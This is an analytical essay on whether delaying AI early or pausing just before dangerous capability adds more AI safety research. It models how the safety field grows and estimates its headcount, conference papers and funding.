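# Slowing AI early or pausing near the danger point: which delay buys more safety research

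## The choice between slowing early and pausing late

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them would like more time before the most capable systems arrive, and delaying AI development is one way to get it. If the world could delay development by one year, should it do so now or just before AI systems become dangerous?

In October 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that a six-month pause should probably come right before someone invents dangerous AI. Others want the delay as early as possible. Both camps think AI could cause a catastrophe, so they mostly disagree about tactics.

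The simplest reason to pause late is that the safety field keeps growing. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on AI safety today and that their number grows by a quarter every year. A year of delay now would seem to add 1,000 person-years of safety work. In four years the field would have about 2,440 people, so the same delay would seem to add well over twice as much.

That arithmetic leaves out one effect of a delay now, which is that dangerous systems also arrive later. If the safety field keeps growing in the meantime, it will have had an extra year of growth by then, so today's headcount may be the wrong measure of how much research an early delay buys. The field would keep growing during the delay if people join simply as the years go by, but if they join because AI keeps getting more impressive, delaying AI would delay the field's growth too.

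The simplest reason against waiting is that nobody may be able or willing to pause later. Someone would have to notice that dangerous systems are close, have the power to halt work on them, and use that power when the systems are worth more money than ever. Alexander, though sympathetic to a late pause, conceded that people might not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI.

### The terms

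Much of safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The field also includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for monitoring systems in use, and the study of how they work internally. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. The two fields overlap, since a model that follows instructions better is both safer and more useful.

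A researcher-year is one person working full time on safety for one year, or two people each doing so for six months. It measures effort, not results, so a year spent on a dead end counts as much as a year that produces a fix. The measure is crude, but researcher-years can be counted, and the argument from the growth of the field is about that count.

The dangerous threshold is the level of AI capability at which an inadequately aligned system could cause a catastrophe. Slowing AI down changes when developers reach that level, but not the level itself. Nobody knows exactly where it lies, so people who discuss timing often use a stand-in. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, describes people who would wait for human-level AI before pausing, and takes that to mean AI that can do most jobs as well as or better than skilled humans. This stand-in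 is rough because a system could be dangerously good at breaking into computers while still being bad at most jobs.

Crunch time is the period shortly before developers deploy systems at the dangerous threshold. It could last years or only months, depending on how fast AI is advancing by then.

An early slowdown is a reduction in the pace of AI progress well before the dangerous threshold. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists several forms this could take, including a general fall in AI funding, a shift of people and money from riskier projects to other work, and a halt to certain categories of research until there is strong confidence that they are safe. A complete stop tomorrow would be an extreme case.

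A late pause, which Alexander calls the "surgical pause", is a halt just short of the dangerous threshold. Its supporters differ on when it should begin. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) would have developers first reach the capability for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) and then hold off on deploying it fully. The system would already exist when the pause begins, so whether this still counts as stopping short of the danger depends on how much harm the system could do from inside the company that built it.

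By Alexander's account, people who debated a pause in 2023 roughly agreed on what it would stop. Governments would ban "frontier" models, for example any model trained with more computing power than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries that didn't join. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would still be allowed, so some AI progress would continue even if the pause succeeded. Chip makers could also keep improving their chips.

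Some people who call for a pause want something much longer. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the EA Forum (the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement), distinguishes a moratorium, which aims to prevent AGI for the long term, from slowing, which buys time to solve alignment or put government measures in place. The choice between early and late only makes sense for delays meant to buy time, because someone who wants no AGI for the foreseeable future has little to gain from choosing when to start.

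### How the debate developed

The question of timing is older than any serious campaign to slow AI. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to work on existential risks, threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord favoured doing direct research on a specific risk later and using the early years to recruit people, gather resources and improve plans. The essay was about scheduling work and did not propose delaying AI. Ord also assumed that most of the risk from AI was roughly 25 to 35 years away.

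Grace argued in the December 2022 essay on slowing AI that people worried about AI should seriously consider slowing it down now. One opposing view Grace had heard was nearly the same as today's case for a late pause, which is to get as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and thousands of people signed it. The EA Forum hosted a debate on pausing that September, and most of the main posts came out between September 16 and 25 (EA Forum, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*). According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for the letter's six-month pause as it stood, although many participants had signed the letter.

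People's positions varied widely. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued for conditional pauses, which Alexander grouped with the surgical pause. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted a pause tied to new regulation. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, and Holly Elmore wanted campaigners to take the case for stopping to the public. Matthew Barnett opposed most forms of pause, worried that a temporary one might last indefinitely. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed even a global pause, should people somehow achieve one. A month later Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re Not Ready*, took nearly the opposite position. Given sole choice, Karnofsky would have the world pause now, but found a partial pause a harder call.

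In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman said that a pause would do much more good later on. He said that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the opportunity to pause when it mattered more.

The argument picked up again in 2026. Jack Clark (2026) summarised Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* in mid-February. Bostrom concluded that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The paper also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

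By early July, *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (Grace, 2026) had also argued for going early. Grace doubted, among other things, that anyone could stop AI at a precisely chosen moment. Dickens added on July 13 that a pause at human level looks harder to achieve than one now, because the temptation to keep going will be stronger. Both were addressing a view that Grace often hears from people concerned about AI, that the world should pause at some point but not yet. Neither was answering Bostrom in particular.

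Someone can hold that view and still welcome an early pause, because preferring one date to another is different from deciding whether to support a pause that is on offer. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, wrote in a forum comment that an international pause in two years would be preferable to one now. Davidson also wrote there that a world about to begin an international pause would be better than the actual one, and described all of these thoughts as very tentative.

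### What the comparison holds fixed

The comparison fixes the delay at one year, whether it comes early or late. People who argue about pausing often change both the date and the length of the delay, which makes it hard to tell which one affects the amount of research. Two years of delay at the threshold could easily allow more research than six months now, but that would be little evidence about which timing is better.

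We can compare a slowdown with a halt by holding the length of the delay fixed. If AI development runs at half speed for two years, it makes one year's worth of progress, and everything afterwards happens a year later than it would have. Development at 80% of full speed for five years makes four years' worth of progress, so it also causes a one-year delay. A complete stop for one year has the same effect.

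Davidson suggested that a slowdown might be better than a pause that causes the same total delay, because developers could keep working on alignment problems as they came up. This reasoning applies to both early and late delays, since developers could slow down near the danger point and governments could order a full stop now. A preference for slowing over stopping is therefore not a reason to act early.

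A fair comparison also needs the same participants on both sides. Alexander gave the example of a West on the verge of dangerous AI with China two years behind. The West could then pause for just under two years and still get there first, so its lead caps the length of the pause. If the West and China stopped together, the cap would go away. One reader made this point in the comments under Grace's 2026 post, and added that people who say a pause could last only a few months are usually thinking of a pause by one side alone. Comparing a worldwide pause now with a pause by one company later, or the reverse, would confuse the effect of the date with the effect of how many developers stop.

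The comparison covers only safety research, not other benefits of a delay. Governments could use an extra year to write laws or set up a regulator, which was the main purpose of the pauses Manheim and Larsen had in mind. The best time for that work might differ from the best time for research. Whether any delay would do more good than harm is a separate question, which Bostrom's paper also considers. A delay could do harm because about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths.

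The question still makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a year of delay gained early remains a full year when AI reaches the danger threshold. The delay might shrink before then, for example if unused chips pile up and developers then make up lost ground. The second is that the world can delay AI for exactly one year and must choose when to do so. Shulman's worry about using up the opportunity fits this second assumption fairly well. Grace rejects the assumption and expects that a pause now would make another pause later more likely.

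## Counting the research that a year of delay adds

Suppose, as an example, that there are 1,100 safety researchers, that their number grows by 25% a year, and that AI reaches the dangerous threshold in five years. These are round numbers, though the first two aren't far from estimates of the real field. In the first year the field grows from 1,100 people to 1,375 and does about 1,230 researcher-years of work. In the fifth year it does about 3,010. Without any delay, the total over the five years is roughly 10,100 researcher-years.

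A one-year delay adds to that total. How much it adds can depend on when the delay happens, but only if AI progress is part of why the field is growing.

Some notation will help. Write N₀ for today's headcount and N(t) for the headcount t years from now. Steady growth gives

N(t) = N₀ · e^(gt)

where e is about 2.718 and g is the growth rate. Growth of 25% a year corresponds to g = 0.223, a little below 0.25 because the growth compounds continuously. The number of researcher-years between two dates is the area under this curve. To get it, subtract the headcount at the start from the headcount at the end and divide by g. The field in the example has 3,357 people after five years, and (3,357 − 1,100) / 0.223 is again about 10,100.

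T is the number of years until AI reaches the dangerous threshold if nobody delays it, and D is the length of the delay in years. Assume for now that none of the delay is lost, so AI reaches the threshold after T + D years.

### If the field grows with the calendar

Calendar-driven growth continues over time regardless of AI progress. For example, university courses and fellowships might keep producing more safety researchers each year even if AI development stopped.

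In that case a slowdown has no effect on the headcount at any given date. The field has 3,357 people five years from now whether or not someone halted AI in the meantime. The only thing that changes is the date of the threshold, which moves from T to T + D. So the delay adds the researcher-years between those two dates:

N(T) · (e^(gD) − 1) / g

This formula does not include the slowdown's starting date. In the example, the field grows from 3,357 people to 4,196 during the sixth year and does 3,761 researcher-years of work. A one-year halt to AI adds that sixth year whether it happens now or at the threshold.

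A one-year halt today could add 3,761 researcher-years of safety work, even though only 1,100 people now work in the field, because most of the gain comes after the halt ends. During the halt, safety researchers put in 1,232 researcher-years. AI development then resumes and takes five more years to reach the threshold, but at every stage of those five years the field is 25% larger than it would have been at the same stage without the halt. Those five years would have produced about 10,100 researcher-years without the halt, so the larger field adds a quarter of that, or about 2,529. Adding the 1,232 from the halt gives 3,761.

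The simple argument for waiting leaves out the second part. When growth depends on calendar time, that part accounts for the whole difference between an early pause and a late one.

A version of the argument goes back at least to November 2022, when Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged more alignment researchers to work on delaying AI, in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They especially valued what they called "end time". In their example, AI progress continues as normal until a lab is about to deploy a very powerful model. A safety test then reveals that the model is misaligned, and the lab slows down and warns the other labs. One reason they gave for valuing this time was that the number of alignment researchers grows each year, so the field should be largest at the end.

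The next day, a commenter called jskatt asked what it means to buy end time. If an action makes AI arrive later, in what sense does the extra time come at the end? For a count of researchers that grows each year, the question has no good answer, because every delay adds its time at the end. Larsen and colleagues had already conceded in the post that simply slowing AI so that it takes a year longer would also bring the benefit of more researchers. But they thought it would not bring extra time with AI systems that can help with the research, or a clearer idea of how the dangerous systems will be built. Those are reasons to think that late research is better, and they don't depend on how many people do it.

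Other writers have assumed something like calendar-driven growth without using the name. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* says that one advantage of advanced AI arriving later is that people working on the risks can grow their resources more before the critical period. This is an advantage only if those resources keep growing during the delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats a one-year delay to superintelligence as one more year of alignment research, which might cut existential risk from AI by about 1%. That estimate doesn't depend on when the delay happens or how large the field is.

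*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a close parallel in the economist Li Gan's formal model of racing AI labs. Safety research in the model builds up a stock of knowledge, and in the main calibration each month adds the same amount as long as a lab keeps the same share of its computing power on safety. The stock on any date then depends only on how much time has passed. Slowing AI delays every later stage of development, so the lab reaches each stage with more safety knowledge. Gan's stock grows linearly and the headcount here grows exponentially, but in both cases the total at the threshold depends on the arrival date and not on how the delay came about.

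For the same reason, a slowdown that delays the threshold by one year adds the same 3,761 researcher-years as a one-year halt.

### If the field grows because AI does

Now suppose that growth is capability-driven, so that it comes from AI becoming more capable and stops if AI progress stops.

The headcount now goes with the level of AI capability instead of the date. If the world halts AI s years from now, the field stays at N(s) people for as long as the halt lasts. When development resumes, the field picks up where it left off and is no larger at any later stage than it would have been anyway. The halt adds only the work that people do while it lasts:

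D · N(s)

In the example, a one-year halt today adds 1,100 researcher-years and a one-year halt at the threshold adds 3,357. Waiting multiplies the gain by N(T)/N(s), about three here. So the simple argument for a late pause is right about how much research the delay adds, provided that AI progress is what makes the field grow.

The size of this advantage depends on how fast the field grows and how far away the threshold is. Waiting multiplies the gain by about 1.6 if the threshold is two years off, and by more than nine if it is ten years off. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have less to gain from waiting than people who expect it in the 2030s, at least in headcount.

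Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also has a counterpart to this case, in which the amount of knowledge that a month of safety research adds may vary with how capable AI is. If a lab halts capability research and keeps its safety share unchanged, each month of the halt adds knowledge at the rate for the capability level where the lab stopped. Gan's model varies the productivity of the research rather than the number of people, but the arithmetic is the same.

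If the number of safety researchers grows with AI capability, the research a slowdown adds depends on how the delay is spread across capability levels. At each level the slowdown covers, it adds the extra time multiplied by the headcount at that level. Half speed for two years, starting now, adds about 1,230 researcher-years, slightly more than a full stop today, because the field still grows a little during the slowdown. Running at five-sixths of full speed all the way to the threshold takes six years instead of five and adds about 2,020 researcher-years.

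*an ai slowdown is better than a pause* supports a gradual slowdown of this kind. It calls for slowing down as soon as possible, so that progress on the scale of 2025's takes five to ten years, and for continuing until superintelligence arrives. Its appeal is that nobody has to pick the right moment to start or stop. That delay would be far longer than one year. Scaled down to a single year of delay, the slowdown yields about 2,020 researcher-years. This recovers a good part of what an immediate halt, at 1,100, gives up, but is still well short of 3,357.

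The choice of headcount also matters to anyone deciding whether to do safety research or work on delaying AI. Emrik, another commenter on the 2022 post, compared the two by the years of research each produces. Someone with n years left before transformative AI can do n years of research. If they could instead delay AI by m years, and p people work on alignment, the delay would add m × p years of research. By this measure, delaying AI is the better use of their time when m × p is greater than n.

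For a small delay today, the right value of p is 3,357 if growth is calendar-driven and 1,100 if it is capability-driven. Someone who gives up one year of research would break even by delaying AI for less than three hours in the first case and about eight hours in the second. Linch, also in the comments, doubted that either delay would be easy to achieve, since perhaps 30,000 people were then trying to advance AI capabilities and only about 300 were working on alignment.

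### If both drive growth

Real growth probably depends on both calendar time and AI capability. We can write the growth rate as g = c + k, where c is the calendar part and k is the capability part, and suppose that the world halts AI s years from now for D years.

Nothing changes before the halt. During it, only the calendar part of growth continues, so the field grows from N(s) people to N(s) · e^(cD) and puts in N(s) · (e^(cD) − 1) / c researcher-years. All of that work is a gain, because the period would not exist without the delay.

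After the halt, the field grows at the full rate again. It starts from a headcount that is e^(cD) times as large as when the halt began, and it stays larger by the same factor all the way to the threshold. Without a halt, the field would have put in (N(T) − N(s)) / g researcher-years over this stretch. The extra work is that amount times (e^(cD) − 1). Add the two gains and the result is

gain = (e^(cD) − 1) · [ N(s)/c + (N(T) − N(s))/g ]

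Both of the earlier formulas are special cases. If all growth is calendar-driven, c equals g and the two terms containing N(s) cancel, which leaves the first formula. As c approaches zero, (e^(cD) − 1)/c approaches D and the gain after the halt disappears, which leaves the second formula, D · N(s).

The table applies the formula to the example, with a one-year halt either today or at the threshold. Without a delay, the five years supply about 10,100 researcher-years.

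| Share of growth that is calendar-driven | Researcher-years added by a halt today | Researcher-years added by a halt at the threshold | Late gain divided by early gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 3,761 | 3,761 | 1.0 |
| Three quarters | 3,040 | 3,654 | 1.2 |
| Half | 2,358 | 3,551 | 1.5 |
| One quarter | 1,712 | 3,452 | 2.0 |
| None | 1,100 | 3,357 | 3.1 |

The cause of the field's growth hardly affects the gain from a late pause, which adds between 3,357 and 3,761 researcher-years in every row, or roughly a third of what the field would have done anyway. The cause matters much more for the early halt, whose gain more than triples from the bottom row to the top. Someone who doesn't know why the field is growing is therefore mainly unsure how much research an early halt would add.

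In this table, an early halt and a late pause add the same amount of research if none of the growth is capability-driven. With any capability-driven growth the late pause adds more, but it adds much more only when a large share of the growth is capability-driven. At an even split, the late pause adds 1.5 times as much research, well below the factor of three that a comparison of headcounts would suggest. If the threshold were two years away instead of five, an even split would give 1,491 researcher-years for a halt today and 1,818 for a late one, a ratio of 1.2.

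### Beyond the headcount

Two delays can add the same amount of research but differ greatly in how much of it involves nearly dangerous systems. In the top row of the table, a halt today and a halt at the threshold each add 3,761 researcher-years. Without any delay, safety researchers put in about 3,009 researcher-years during the last year of AI progress before the threshold. A halt today raises that year's figure to 3,761, because the field is 25% larger by then, so only 752 of the extra researcher-years fall in that year. With a halt at the threshold, all 3,761 extra researcher-years involve systems that are almost dangerous.

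Anyone who thinks late research is much more useful could therefore accept the tie and still prefer to wait. Alexander gave this kind of reason for the surgical pause in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that researchers would have more advanced AIs to experiment on, not that there would be more researchers.

The count also assumes that a halt wouldn't lead anyone to change jobs. Larsen and colleagues thought that AI labs might move some capabilities researchers to alignment if safety arguments convinced them. If a halt had that effect, it would add more research than the table shows. An early halt could gain more from this than a late one, because people who switched early and stayed would have more years in the field before the threshold. But obtaining a delay also takes researchers' time. Larsen and colleagues wanted 40 to 60% of alignment researchers to focus on buying time, and each year one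 of them spends on that is a year taken from research.

Developers may also make up some of an early delay before AI reaches the threshold. If they made up half of the lost time, a halt today would add about 1,780 researcher-years in the calendar-driven case, and the late pause would add clearly more research instead of about the same amount.

A different weakness of the late pause is that it might never happen. If the world will get at most one of the two halts, the late one must be about two thirds as likely as the early one to match it in expected researcher-years, assuming capability and the calendar contribute equally to growth. If growth depends only on capability, one third as likely is enough. If it depends only on the calendar, the two must be equally likely.

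## How fast the safety field is growing, and why

The field in that example had 1,100 people and grew by 25% a year. The real field also had about 1,100 people in September 2025, but its growth rate depends heavily on the measure. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people at safety organisations nearly tripled, while the number of safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences rose fifteenfold. Funding began to grow rapidly later and is on course to roughly triple in 2026.

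### People

Stephen McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. A September 2025 update raised those figures to about 600 and 500.

The method is to list every known safety organisation and estimate how many people at each work on safety. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. An AI search tool helped find them, and the staff numbers are mostly estimates from the organisations' websites.

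Counts of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year. A curve fitted to technical staff alone, from 2010 to 2025, gives only 21%. Part of the gap comes from the longer period, but most of it comes from the non-technical count, which rose fivefold in three years. That rise is hard to believe because nearly 300 of the 489 non-technical people on the 2025 list work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Unless those organisations almost tripled in size, the 2022 count must have missed many of their staff. Technical staff doubled between the two counts, or grew 26% a year. An estimate of 20% to 30% therefore looks safer than 40%.

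If AI progress makes the field grow, five years of growth at 21% a year would give a late pause 2.6 times as many researchers as an early one. At 40% a year, it would have 5.4 times as many.

Several readers objected that the list counts only people employed at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that the field is larger. The list leaves out many academics, people who do safety work without calling it that, and most Chinese research groups. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The list also overcounts in places. It has 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work is relevant. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

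A count that is too low can still give the right growth rate if the number of people it misses is growing at the same rate as the number it includes. The papers suggest that the uncounted group is growing faster.

### Papers

Between 2019 and mid-2026, three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers. A language model read each title and abstract and labelled 2,328 of the papers as AI safety papers.

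| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Some of this growth is due to machine learning expanding as a whole, since the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. But safety's share of accepted papers also rose about twentyfold over those years.

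Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full text were. The check relies on a fixed list of organisations and misses about one affiliation in ten, which is far too small an error to change this conclusion. The headcount covers the dedicated community, which is growing more slowly than the rest of the field.

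A fifteenfold rise in papers doesn't mean fifteen times as much research effort. A professor might write one safety paper and spend the rest of the year on something else. A classifier given only titles and abstracts also can't easily distinguish work on catastrophic risk from work that borrows its vocabulary, and researchers have more reason to borrow it once the subject is popular. The two largest categories are interpretability (the study of how models work internally), with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Some of that work would probably exist under another name even if nobody worried about dangerous AI.

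The conferences also miss much of the safety field's work, which comes out as preprints, reports and blog posts instead. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

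These are commitments, and the recipients will spend much of the money later. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. Forecasts have also changed quickly. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) still said that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

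The best source for the other funders is a running digest on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. It lists Coefficient at $409 million in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient's own figure because it covers a slightly different set of grants. All the funders together total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because a few of the funders give to each other, but funding will probably still roughly triple if the forecasts hold.

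The digest lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, as giving $60 million in 2025 and $200 million in 2026. An earlier forecast for 2026 was $350 million, made by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. The 2025 figure may also overstate giving to AI safety, because Longview describes its giving that year as covering catastrophic and existential risks in general. Money can also take a while to get from donors to researchers. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million.

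The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has an even wider gap between what it owns and what it spends. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nearly all of that, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The digest therefore counts the foundation's AI safety spending in 2025 as zero.

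*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion within a year. The money is shared among causes that include health research, jobs and children's mental health. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The digest expects $250 million of the foundation's 2026 giving to go to AI safety, but that is an outsider's estimate.

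Spending inside the AI companies is the largest unknown. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but it gives no amount. The 2025 headcount lists 40 technical safety people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but those figures are also guesses. The companies' funding for outsiders is easier to see and much smaller. In the same document, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant. An AI Safety Fund that leading developers set up with philanthropists in 2023 has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

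### Why money grows faster than research

A funder can double its budget in a year, but the organisations it supports usually can't double their staff that fast and keep working well. For example, Resolution, a new alignment group, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years from now. Even at 80 people, the full grant comes to $2 million each. Some of the money will go to other groups, and much of it will pay for computing power and for salaries well above what nonprofits normally offer. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the total depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs.

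Plenty of people want to do safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60 of them, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, accepts 4 to 7% of applicants. Some of the people it turns away would presumably be good researchers, but there are too few experienced people to select and supervise them. Coefficient likewise describes its own staff's time as the main limit on its work.

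Training safety researchers takes years. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent staff, and now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Some of them will become mentors themselves, but they need time to gain experience, however much funding is available.

Computing power is another limit. OpenAI points out that some alignment research needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, which outsiders often lack. Inside a lab, safety researchers compete with everyone else for chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra for safety has to come from the other two. If a lab hires twice as many safety researchers but gives them no more chips,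 it probably won't get twice as much research. Money can also buy work from AI systems, which a headcount doesn't include.

### What makes the field grow

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The number of safety papers doubled in 2023 and then rose from 101 to 370 in 2024, the largest proportional rise of any year in the count. Conferences accept papers months after submission, so 2024 was the first year in which nearly all the papers could have begun as a response to ChatGPT. This timing fits well with the idea that advances in AI capabilities drive the growth of safety research.

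But the field was already growing before ChatGPT came out. Safety papers at the conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022. A comment on McAleese's 2022 post cites a study that found fewer than 20 new alignment preprints and Alignment Forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022, with forum posts growing much faster than preprints. Coefficient began funding the field in 2015 and made its first grant to what became MATS in 2019.

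The growth could have been a reaction to earlier systems, however. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and the number of technical safety staff began to grow faster around 2020. AI has become more capable in every year for which there are data, so the data can't show how the field grows when AI isn't improving.

One crude way to separate the two is to suppose that calendar time caused all the growth in papers before ChatGPT and kept contributing at the same rate afterwards. Calendar time would then account for about three fifths of the growth rate between 2022 and 2025 if we start from 2019, but only a third if we start from 2020. This estimate is too unreliable to settle the question, because it changes so much when we drop a single year with nine papers. It also probably overstates the effect of calendar time, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 must have drawn some people into the field.

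Funding followed a different schedule. Coefficient's technical safety grantmaking was slow in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT, then rose from $46 million to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient says better AI had made experimental safety work more tractable, so funding and talent had become the main limits. It attributes the still larger increase in 2026 to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, and the revenue of the leading AI companies. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, likewise says the foundation is trying to keep pace with advances in AI (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*). Funders may not know exactly why they give more, but both of these cite AI's growing capabilities.

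Part of the rise in safety funding comes from Coefficient deciding to give more to all its causes and learning to do it faster. Its biosecurity grants went from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026, growing nearly as fast as its AI safety grants. It is also expanding its work on global health and farm animals. But AI is part of the reason it expects to have more money to give.

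### What a pause would do to growth

Some of the field's growth would continue through a halt in AI progress, whatever caused its growth so far. Resolution would still have its grant and hiring plan, Redwood and Epoch would have two or three years of funding, and MATS would have far more applicants than places. Coefficient argues that organisations need calendar time to expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

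Governments have also built institutions that would keep running through a year without new models. The UK and US institutes for AI safety and the EU's AI Office all date from 2023 or 2024, and together they account for about 135 people on the 2025 list, or nearly a fifth of the field's apparent growth since 2022. Advances in AI probably helped prompt their creation, but they have public budgets, so growth that began because of AI progress can continue for a while without it.

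Funding is more fragile over a longer pause, because much of it depends on what AI companies are worth. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion consists of interests in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes, and Stan (2026) noted in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since gone public.

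If a government stopped these companies from building better models, their shares would probably fall, and the donations would fall with them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that even funders who made their money elsewhere, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are heavily invested in AI. One commenter thought this might be fine, because money for safety could be worth much less if AI had stalled. That argument is less reassuring if the stall is a deliberate pause meant to allow more safety research.

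A long enough pause could therefore shrink the field, which neither kind of growth allows for. It could also make AI safety feel less urgent to donors and recruits who joined because they expected dangerous systems within a few years. But a government that halted AI on safety grounds would be telling everyone that the danger was real, and might fund the research itself. No precedent shows which effect would be larger.

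During a one-year halt, the field would probably still grow because of the commitments and the queue of applicants, but probably more slowly than normal, given the reasons funders cite. If between a quarter and three quarters of the growth depends on calendar time, a late pause adds between 1.2 and 2 times as much research as an early one in the five-year example. The data can't narrow that range much further.

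Even if the field grows during a halt, it might not keep all of that gain. If organisations spend the year filling jobs they already have the money for, they would have filled many of those jobs a year or two later anyway. The field would be larger when AI development resumed than it would have been without the halt, but part of that difference would disappear before AI reached the dangerous threshold.

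## How much of an early slowdown lasts until the threshold

The researcher-year counts so far are mostly based on the assumption that a one-year delay to AI stays a one-year delay. But AI could recover some of the lost time if, for example, governments forbade any training run larger than today's for one year. During the ban, chip factories would keep delivering, and AI companies would use the new chips to serve customers. Researchers would test better training methods on small models, companies would collect more data, and revenue from existing products would keep investors interested. When the ban ended, developers could quickly train a model they could not have trained a year earlier. Progress would then be faster than before the ban until they had used up what accumulated during it.

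People call that stock of unused chips, data and methods an overhang. Persistence is the fraction of an early delay that remains when AI reaches the dangerous threshold. If a one-year halt now delays AI's arrival at the threshold by only six months, its persistence is one half.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, describes two extremes. At one, AI progress follows a curve that depends on the date, so developers return to it once the limit lifts and none of the delay lasts (a persistence of zero). At the other, progress resumes at its old rate and all of the delay lasts (a persistence of one). AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

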